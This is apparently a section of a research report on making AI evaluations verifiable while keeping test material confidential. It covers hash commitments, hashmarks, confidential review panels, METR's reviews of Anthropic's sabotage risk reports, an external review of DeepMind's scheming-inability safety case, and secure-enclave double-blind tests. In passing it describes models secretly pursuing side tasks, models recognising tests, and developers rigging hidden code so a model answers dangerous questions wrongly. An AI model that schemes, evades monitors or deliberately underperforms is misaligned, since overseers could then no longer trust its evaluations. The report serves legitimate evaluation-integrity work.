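To substitute another file without detection, the owner would need two different inputs with the same hash. With a sound 256-bit function, the best general method of finding them takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. An outsider testing guesses about the file would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values.

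The owner has to keep an exact copy of the file and the random value r, because losing either makes the commitment useless. The number of published commitments also matters, because an owner that committed to 20 versions of a test could later open whichever one suited it.

A hash of the whole answer key, 1,000 letters in a row, would be safe even without the random value, because there are 4^1000 possible keys. But an owner that wants to reveal answers one at a time has to hash each of them separately, and an attacker can then recover the entire key by hashing the four possible letters and matching the results to the published hashes. If the owner mixes each question's public text into the hash, the attacker needs four guesses per question, or 4,000, which a laptop can make in well under a second. Hashing each answer with its own secret random value prevents this.

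### One value for 1,000 questions

Separate commitments would leave the owner with 1,000 values to publish. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces them to one. The owner starts by hashing each question together with its answer and its own random value. The result is called a leaf:

leaf = H(random value ‖ question ‖ answer)

The owner adds 24 dummy leaves to bring the total to 1,024, which is 2^10, and then hashes the leaves in neighbouring pairs:

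parent = H(left ‖ right)

This produces 512 hashes. Pairing and hashing those produces 256, and after ten rounds a single hash remains, called the root. The owner has to publish only the root.

If the regulator later asks for question 437, the owner hands over the question, its answer, its random value and ten other hashes, one from each level of the tree below the root. The regulator computes the leaf for question 437, joins it to the first of the ten hashes and hashes the pair. It then joins the result to the next hash and hashes again, and so on up the tree. If the final result equals the published root, question 437 was in the set when the owner published the root. The ten hashes take 320 bytes and reveal none of the other 999 questions. A set of a million questions would need 20 hashes.

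The random values are needed here too, because one of the ten hashes is the leaf of a neighbouring question. Without the random values, a developer could guess that question and check the guess by hashing it.

If the commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, a regulator can ask to see questions it picks at random, and a cryptographic proof can refer to the root without revealing the test file.

### Hashmarks

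Bricman proposes the hashmark, a test whose questions are public and whose answers are published only as hashes. Anyone can put the questions to a model, hash its replies and see which ones match. People who already know an answer can confirm it, but others should learn very little from the hashes. The hashes cannot include secret random values, because then nobody could check an answer without the owner's help.

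To build a benchmark with hashed answers, several experts write questions and answers on a dangerous subject. They hash each answer together with the text of its question, then send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way and send back the hashes. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. This lets the auditor discard doubtful questions without reading the answers.

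Mixing in the question prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashes and using it on the whole test. Bricman's other protection is a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary 2023 processor. That would not protect the four-option chemistry test, because 4,000 guesses would take one core less than three days. Bricman therefore wants questions whose answers are obscure but unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical or its structure in a fixed notation. Trying a list of 10,000 chemical names on one question would take a single core about a week, but a thousand cores could do it in ten minutes.

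Replies have to match exactly, so a correct answer with a different spelling counts as wrong, and the score comes out too low.

A language model can also shorten the attacker's list of candidate answers. It may seldom give the right answer first but include it in 100 attempts, and the attacker can check all 100 against the hash in under two hours. Bricman replies that a hashmark only has to make the answers hard to uncover, and that a model with the answer among its guesses already has the knowledge to some extent. But he concedes that confirming which guess is right would help an attacker, and better models will need fewer guesses.

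The public questions create the same attention hazard as a list of topics. Bricman considers hiding the serious questions among harmless ones, which makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions are serious, a model could score 90% while getting every serious question wrong, or 10% while getting them all right. Because the questions are public, a developer could also train its model to refuse them.

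A hashmark does not prevent false reports, which is its largest drawback for a verifier. A developer can claim that its private model did badly, or perfectly, and nobody outside can check. Bricman accepts that his scheme is useful only to people who have direct access to a model and want to know what it can do.

### What a commitment cannot show

The regulator in the chemistry example has several reasons to doubt the score of 870. A commitment removes only one, the suspicion that the owner changed the questions after seeing the model's answers, and only if the owner eventually shows somebody the file.

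A commitment can show that test material hasn't changed, but not that its answers are correct. If Epoch AI had published a hash of the FrontierMath problems at launch, the hash would have matched the file even with its errors. An auditor with access to both the original and the corrected version could later have used the hash to confirm which was the original, then counted the changes. But the hash would not have revealed OpenAI's access to most of the solutions, because a hash doesn't record who has read the file.

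A commitment also does not prove that the score came from the questions in the file. An owner could commit to 1,000 hard questions and then test the model on 1,000 easy ones. When the regulator opened the file, the hash would match and the questions would look hard enough. Committing to the transcripts as well would not solve this, because a dishonest owner could invent them. Somebody has to watch the test, or the computer that runs it has to produce a record that outsiders can check.

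### The unpublished White House framework

In August 2026 the White House decided to withhold even the description of a testing programme. The programme stems from an executive order of 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily give the US government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive it. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, the order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and gives the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on which models it covers. The tests were therefore secret from the start, and the dispute is about the framework, the document that governs how the reviews work.

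Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order did not require the White House to publish the framework. On 4 August officials went through it with invited companies and told them it would stay private. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.

The White House defended withholding the tests by arguing that they could contain classified information, and a spokesperson told reporters that it had no intention of broadcasting everything that was unclassified, as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* recounts. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for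 AI model release*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of them, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the office's letter, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI companies about the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The office says the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Another record is a draft order that includes legal discussion. The last is the seven-page framework itself, which the office withholds by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.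 The office says it could not reasonably release any part of the 60 pages separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

Most critics accept that some secrecy is necessary. One told The Daily Signal, in *SCOOP* (2026), that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He would protect details that could help with a cyberattack, and publish the criteria and the definition of a covered model. Otherwise, he argues, the public can't tell whether a model passed on its merits or through political favour. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a more practical worry in the industry, that companies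 that were not at the briefing may stay out of a voluntary scheme they know little about. Semafor also reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right later signed a letter calling for publication. The framework was still private in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the things that remained unclear.

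The government has a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names, because publishing them could expose commercial relationships and show hackers where to look for an unreleased model. Its case for withholding the definitions and criteria is weaker. Secrecy does little to stop developers from using them to keep a model just below the threshold, because the invited companies, which build the most advanced models, have already been through the framework with officials. It also leaves everyone else unable to tell what a completed review means.

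The office could also have published a commitment to the seven pages without revealing their contents. A judge or congressional committee that later read the framework could then have checked whether the government had changed the rules between one company's review and the next. This would not have satisfied the critics, who want to know what the rules are.

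## Showing chosen material to chosen parties under contract

An owner that won't publish its test material can still show it to a few people who sign a contract to keep it secret. It may show them everything or only selective evidence (chosen parts or a redacted version). Qualified reviewers can then judge whether the questions are sound and the grading is fair, which they could not learn from a hash. The public still has to trust someone, but it can trust a few reviewers who have less to gain than the owner. Developers also receive test material under contract, usually because an owner cannot test their models without sending them the questions.

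### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to place the evidence for every safety claim in one of three tiers, and to limit the strength of the claim based on the tier. Suppose a developer submits a paper claiming that a model knows too little to help anyone make a weapon, because it answered only 300 of the 1,000 hazardous chemistry questions correctly, little better than guessing.

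| Tier | Who sees the test material | What the paper could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The full conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary, the reasons for redactions and a statement from the reviewers | The conclusion, with the reviewers' qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | That the test took place and what it found, as background only |

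The public tier is the default, and authors who want to use the controlled tier must explain why publication would create a material risk. The restricted tier is for material that even a confidential panel could not handle, such as a live system for measuring how far a model helps with weapons. Ordinary reviewers check the choice of tier, and the panel can decide that material is harmless enough to publish.

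In the restricted tier, a paper may not claim that the model is below a danger threshold or that the evidence supports its release. If the paper's main finding depends on such a claim, it does not belong at the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling". At present a company that shows nothing can make the same claim as one that shows everything, and the rule would end that advantage. But the rule limits claims according to who has seen the evidence, regardless of how good the test is. A developer could therefore be allowed to claim less about an excellent test that was too dangerous to share than about a mediocre one that it had shown to a panel.

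The paper includes an invented example of a controlled review. A developer claims that its model stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 prompts. The panel receives every prompt, the instructions for the model that graded the replies, the individual scores, the reasons for the threshold and a hash identifying the model version. It finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. First, the grading model disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the developer had not allowed for this in its result. If that rate held for the whole set, about 190 grades would be in doubt. Second, the developer had tested the model without the software that would let it act as an agent. Third, the developer had not checked whether the model noticed that it was being tested. Readers of the developer's published paper would learn of all three problems without seeing the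 prompts.

### Capture and leaks

The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They would read the material in a secure environment run by a host, such as a national AI safety institute, which would log their access and forbid local copies. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on each paper. The pilot would cover at most five papers per conference. A single expert could review material with no dangerous content, such as a large set of harmless prompts.

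One objection is that companies could capture the reviewers, since few people are qualified to do this work and many of them have ties to the companies they would review. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude a member from any case involving a co-author from the past five years, a funder from the past two, a company in which the member has a sizeable shareholding, or a close relative's employer. Their paper is inconsistent about who may join. The main text limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of national institutes, but an appendix also allows researchers from independent evaluation groups, provided that no single leading developer supplies most of the group's money. A group that gets 40% of its income from one developer could therefore still judge that developer's rivals.

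The other objection is that the material may leak. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the risk is real, but answer that it calls for careful rules rather than an exemption from review. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, collect such rules from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, access to only the files a person needs, and reading rooms on the company's premises. They consider leaks unlikely and think these safeguards can probably contain the risk. But they also mention that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, which these rules would hardly prevent and an access log would not show.

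Reviewers can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026 at the non-profit, which tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but each additional reviewer who stores confidential material gives attackers another place to look for it.

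A company could avoid the scheme by not submitting its claims to a conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim when a company won't show its evidence even in confidence. The reply is weak for the claims that matter most, because companies usually make those in reports they publish themselves. Any confidential review of these reports depends on the company's own policy.

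### Anthropic's redacted risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish risk reports assessing the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Anthropic may redact sensitive details, for example about its training methods or the organisations it works with. It aims to have independent outsiders review the reports, and gives these reviewers a less redacted version.

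METR (2025) carried out the first review of this kind. It read the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage, then obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR found the redactions justified on balance.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes an assessment of the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report concerned the chance that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. For each redaction, METR considered the scope, the stated reason, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property, but METR found that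 one of these contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. The fifth was for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions affected the review more. They led METR to drop one objection and to treat others as less serious. In them, Anthropic also said that the experiments using SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological faults, and that the model was probably less capable at this than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments.

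METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major criticisms of the argument. The tests of the model's intentions used artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised as tests. The main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

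The review therefore gave the public some assurance that the redactions did not hide a reason to reject the report. METR gave a similar assurance at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, writing that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. But in the Opus 4.6 review, METR did not assess whether information that Anthropic had disclosed only in private correspondence should have been published. If a company leaves an awkward fact out of a report from the start, there is no redaction to show readers that something is missing.

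A reviewer can also accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. METR (2026) examined the part of a later Anthropic report that dealt with models automating research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its own conclusion partly on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Someone told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that it found the report's evidence inadequate.

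The independence of a review also depends on who commissions it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not used this power for the risk report of August 2026. METR did publish reviews of two sections of that report in October and November.

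*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but warns that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside reviewers only partly correct this if they mainly read what the company has written. METR has also had more direct access. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

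### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

A review conducted with little help from the developer shows the value of such access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case, working from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft at the end.

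The reviewers had the questions and scoring code, because DeepMind had already released its tests, but they lacked information about how the company would use the model and what the tests were meant to establish. They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written the case as research. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers did not know whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not know whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. If DeepMind had written a list of hazards or an estimate of the remaining risk, the reviewers had not seen it.

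The reviewers still found a serious weakness in DeepMind's argument. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, so a harmful AI would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Anyone could have made this objection using public sources. The reviewers also concluded that the test results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

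The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing what DeepMind could have told them. They write that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents. They recommend that developers give reviewers the prompts, the thresholds and the reasons for them, sample transcripts and examples of failures. If a developer must keep some evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

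The work took about four person-months, or roughly 600 hours. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel. The panel would have less to do, because a paper makes narrower claims than a whole safety case and no one would have to hunt for documents. But its members could still read only a fraction of a large test in that time.

### Random samples

When reviewers can read only part of a test and the owner chooses which part, the sample proves very little. If 50 of the 1,000 answers in the chemistry key were wrong, the owner could easily find 59 sound questions to show the regulator. It could do so even if the other 941 were all faulty. Even an honest owner might show only its best work. The sample question on the STREAM checklist shows readers what the questions look like, but not how many of them are wrong.

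If the regulator picks at random, the owner cannot steer it away from the faults. The chance that a sample contains at least one flawed question is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of flawed questions and n is the number the regulator reads. With p = 0.05 and n = 59, P is about 0.95. The formula allows the same question to come up twice. A regulator that draws 59 different questions from the 1,000 does slightly better, with a chance of 95.6%. If all 59 turn out to be sound, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the questions are flawed.

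Rarer flaws require much larger samples. For the same 95% chance, the regulator needs 29 questions if 10% of them are flawed, but about 260 of the 1,000 if 1% are. If only one question is flawed, a sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it.

The owner must publish a commitment to the whole set, such as the root of a Merkle tree, before the regulator draws question numbers. The owner then opens the questions with those numbers. If it knew the numbers before committing, it could correct those questions and leave the rest. The regulator should count any question the owner refuses to open as flawed, because otherwise the owner could withhold the bad ones. The public may also suspect the owner and regulator of agreeing on the numbers in advance. To address this, the two can derive the numbers, under a rule published beforehand, from something neither controls, such as a national lottery draw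 held after the commitment.

The formula assumes that the regulator recognises a flaw when it sees one. FrontierMath suggests that recognising a flaw is harder than drawing a sample that contains one. The reviewers who checked a random subsample of its problems found errors in about 5%, while a later audit found them in 42%. At the higher rate, a random sample of just six problems would have had a 96% chance of containing a faulty one, so the first reviewers probably saw many faulty problems and passed most of them. If a reviewer notices only half the flaws, a flaw rate of 5% is in effect 2.5%, and the sample has to grow from 59 questions to 119.

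Sampling also makes the test less secret. A regulator that draws 59 of the 1,000 questions sees about 6% of the test. If ten regulators drew independent samples, they would together see about 456 questions. They could share one sample instead, but nine of them would then have to trust the tenth to draw it fairly.

### The developer as recipient

Developers sometimes need confidential knowledge to make a model safer. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, checked what it could share and then gave Anthropic a set of nuclear risk indicators. The indicators are signs that a conversation has moved from ordinary subjects, such as nuclear power or medicine, towards building a weapon. A developer can use them to recognise dangerous requests without receiving the weapons secrets that the indicators are based on.

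The owner's choice of what to show matters less here, because Anthropic needed the indicators to help it identify dangerous conversations, not to judge a claim by the agency. The agency also had every reason to choose well. But an outsider would have to take the agency's word that the indicators covered the main dangers.

To test a model, an owner has to send it the actual questions rather than a list of warning signs. Encryption protects each question on its way to the developer's API, but the servers there ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can answer. The owner can keep the answer key and scoring rules on its own computers and grade the replies there, but this gives limited protection, because anyone who has the 1,000 chemistry questions can get a good chemist to write a new key. Bucknall and colleagues therefore stress that evaluators need to know that nobody is observing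 or recording their questions.

A no-retention agreement requires the developer to delete the questions and replies after the test and forbids training on them. If the developer broke a written agreement, the test's owner would have a stronger case in court than if it had only a verbal promise, like OpenAI's over FrontierMath.

The owner would first have to find out, though, and it receives only the model's replies from the developer's servers. It cannot see whether the questions remain in an error log, a backup or a system that screens requests for abuse. Nor can it tell whether an employee read them during the test, which would do harm even if the developer deleted every copy afterwards. Even an honest developer cannot prove that it kept no copies, because it can only show that a particular copy is gone.

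### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, limits the damage a broken promise could do by dividing its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set and use it to practise or train models. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set through their developers' APIs, so those companies' servers receive the puzzles. It does not send the private set to such APIs, and uses it for competitions in which entrants' submitted programs run without an internet connection.

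If a company kept a copy of the semi-private puzzles, the private ones would still be safe. But the strongest commercial models do not take the private test, because their developers will not hand over the weights. The scores that attract the most attention therefore come from the less protected set. That protection also weakens as more companies are tested, because each must keep its promise. If each of 20 companies had a 2% chance of letting the puzzles leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about a third.

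An owner can look for signs of a broken promise by holding some questions back. Suppose the owner of the chemistry test divides its 1,000 questions at random into two halves and sends only one half to the developer. A year later, it tests the developer's next model on both halves. If the model gets 92% of the shared questions right and 87% of the withheld ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 tests. A gap of two percentage points could easily arise by chance. On a test of dangerous knowledge, where a developer may want a low score, the suspicious result would be a lower score on the shared half.

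The comparison exposes the second half too, so the owner needs new questions each time it repeats the comparison. The comparison also does not detect a developer that trains its next model to refuse whole topics it saw in the first half, because the scores on both halves would fall together.

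## Running the test where neither side can read the other's material

A developer's promise to delete the questions matters less if the developer never receives them in readable form. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current ways of testing closed models protect the evaluator's privacy particularly badly. With confidential computation, the owner sends its 1,000 chemistry questions and the developer sends its model to the same enclave, where the test runs. The enclave releases the agreed result and shuts down. Nobody reads the questions or the weights except the side that supplied them.

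A trusted host such as NIST can do much the same without special chips. But the host could read whatever the two sides hand over, and some developers would not want a government agency to hold their weights. An enclave replaces most of the trust in the host with trust in a chip and its software.

Companies already use enclaves to protect what people type into AI systems. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had built a platform with Apple for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling users' AI requests privately on servers. Anthropic has published design principles for a service that would protect users' messages, the model's weights, or both. A model test needs the same parts, but its two customers distrust both each other and the operator.

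### What the chip does

*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, starts from two things a dishonest cloud company could do to a customer. It could read the data on its machines, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back a false result. An enclave is meant to prevent both unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer collude, and the customer has to judge how likely collusion is.

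The protection depends on two kinds of key. The chip derives a signing key, which the maker certifies, from secret numbers that the maker burned into it. It also generates a temporary key each time an enclave starts and uses that key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The temporary key stays in dedicated hardware that no software should be able to read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who opened the machine and inspected its memory should therefore find only scrambled data, although researchers have broken several of these protections. Software inside the enclave uses keys that exist only in the protected memory to encrypt whatever it writes to disk.

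Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), so a useful enclave has to include the GPU as well as the main processor. The two chips encrypt the data they exchange. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system of this kind, which combines Intel's memory protection with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and lets a user verify each chip separately.

Encrypted memory does not protect the questions if the software inside the enclave is malicious, because that software handles them in readable form and could copy them out. Software that isn't malicious can still be insecure. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, which could let an administrator change the code after everyone had checked it. The enclave therefore runs a stripped-down operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its programs can send out only what the parties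 have agreed. The owner then needs to confirm that the enclave is actually running this software.

### The check before any data moves

The owner makes the check from its own computer before it sends a single question.

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the test program, and its hashes are known as measurements. A change to any layer changes its measurement.
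2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and puts the public key into a report with the measurements.
3. A key rooted in the chip's hardware signs the report. The signed report is an attestation.
4. The owner checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares each measurement with the value it expects. It also checks that the report contains a random number that the owner has just supplied, which stops the operator from reusing an old report.
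5. If everything matches, the owner encrypts the questions so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them. The developer makes the same check before it sends the weights. If one measurement is wrong, neither sends anything.

The fresh key in the report ties the connection to the software the owner has just checked. Without it, an operator could show a genuine report from one machine and send the questions to another. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research lab, describes a private chat prototype that also protects the connection. The user's computer creates a new key pair for each session and agrees on a shared secret with the enclave, so that no one else can read the messages on their way to the protected chip.

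A measurement shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To learn which one, the owner needs the source code and a reproducible build, a way of compiling the code that produces an identical file every time. The owner or an auditor can then compile the published code, hash the result and compare the hash with the one in the attestation. If an operator substitutes other software, a single outsider can expose it by rebuilding the code and publishing the mismatch.

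This check has two weak points. The first is that the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, are not open source, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues reply that customers already rely on the maker for the signing keys, and that every customer gets the same low-level code, so a cloud operator cannot alter it for one victim. An owner can also refuse a chip whose code is out of date. The second is that something may escape measurement. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that WhatsApp's enclave loaded some settings after measurement, so a malicious insider could have made it run other code without changing the hash.

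### Code that neither side will show

These checks protect one customer from a cloud company, and they can also protect two customers from each other if both can read the program. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, announces which is larger, deletes everything and stops. Both read the program and check the attestation before sending their balances.

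An AI test is harder because part of the program is secret. The developer has to supply the code that runs its model, which reveals the model's design. The owner has to supply the code that submits the questions and marks the replies, which may reveal the scoring rules. A side that approves the other's code without being able to read it risks having its own material copied out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues answer that a secret program is made of smaller functions, which are made of still smaller ones, and at some depth the pieces contain no secrets. A model's code consists mostly of operations such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. If the developer writes it with public libraries such as PyTorch, those operations are open source, and the secret is how the developer combines them. The two sides can therefore agree on a list of approved functions that compute inside the enclave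 and cannot send anything over a network. The developer blacks out the sensitive passages of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those passages use only functions on the list.

For the chemistry test, the developer might black out everything between the line that takes in a question and the line that returns a letter. The owner would not learn how the model worked, but it would know that the hidden part could not send the question anywhere. The owner could black out part of its marking code under the same rule.

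The list controls where data can go, but does not prevent deliberately wrong answers. A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, so arithmetic is enough to recognise a question about toxic gas and choose the wrong multiple-choice answer. A developer that wanted a low score could put such a step in the blacked-out code without breaking the rule. The owner would know that the approved code had run, but not whether customers use the same code.

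PySyft, OpenMined's software for these tests, also requires both sides to approve every run. The side that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other extra power. Either side can upload a mock version of its material, such as invented questions in the right format, so the other can write and debug its code. Both sides then upload the real material, read each other's redacted code and record their approval. The enclave runs nothing until it has both approvals, and it sends the result only to the recipients the two sides chose.

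Joint approval also prevents a developer from quietly trying 27 versions of a model and announcing the best score, because the owner has to approve each attempt and can count them. The developer also has reason to read the proposed marking code closely, because code that could return long passages of text might leak parts of the model along with the score. The approval therefore has to cover the form of the result as well.

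### A rehearsal with public material

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this procedure by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The partners used public stand-ins for confidential material. GPT-2, a small model, replaced one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, replaced the institute's questions.

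Each organisation kept its material on its own server, beside a mock version that the other could inspect. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, and staff at both organisations reviewed and signed it. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud then collected the model and the questions, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. The enclave used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

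With everyone on a call, writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The test involved only a public model and five questions, so one with trade secrets and lawyers would presumably take much longer. Participants also found the procedure showed them too much technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

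The researcher could see the whole architecture of GPT-2, which a developer would normally hide, and the tool for redacting code came later. OpenMined now acknowledges that the trial did not reach its main milestone, because neither organisation trusted the enclave with real secrets.

### Tying a score to a model

An enclave can also produce evidence for people who took no part in the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage scheme that lets a regulator or customer check later which model got which score on which test.

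- An enclave can compress the model if it is too large for the test machine, and publish an attestation linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
- An enclave runs the owner's test on the model. It publishes an attestation in a public log, linking the hashes of the model and the test to a single overall result.
- The developer serves the model to customers from an enclave too. That enclave compares the model's hash with the log before accepting it, and each reply comes with an attestation that names the model's score.

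In the chemistry example, the log would give the regulator the hash of the questions behind the figure of 870. If the owner had published a commitment beforehand, and the enclave hashed the same file with the same random value, the regulator could see that the two matched and that the owner had not swapped in easier questions. A commitment alone could not show this. The regulator might also suspect that the developer submitted a different model from the one it sells. The third stage addresses this, but only if the developer agrees to run its commercial service in enclaves. No attestation would reveal a wrong answer key or show whether the model had seen the questions before.

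The prototype used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which offered no protected GPU, so the model had to run on CPUs. The team chose Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, and compressed it to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summaries and toxic replies, and repeated the runs on machines without enclaves.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
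|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, compressed model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, model at higher precision | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, half of whose cores the model could not use. The lack of a GPU had a much larger effect. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues state that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their own prices give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure fits the four-core run without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

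Compression matters more to a regulator than cost does. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower in the enclave than the higher-precision version on the GPU, which the paper attributes to the lower precision and a difference in context size. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a drop like that would make the compressed model look safer than the one on sale. The attestation would prove which model the compressed version came from, but not that both could answer the same chemistry questions.

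Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could repeat a test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader could rely on the enclave they trusted. This makes the score more credible but puts the questions at greater risk, because breaking any one of the enclaves would be enough to leak them.

### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

In August 2026, organisations used the method with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. Google DeepMind's partners were OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and MLCommons, which produces benchmarks.

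In one test, AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In the other, the Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

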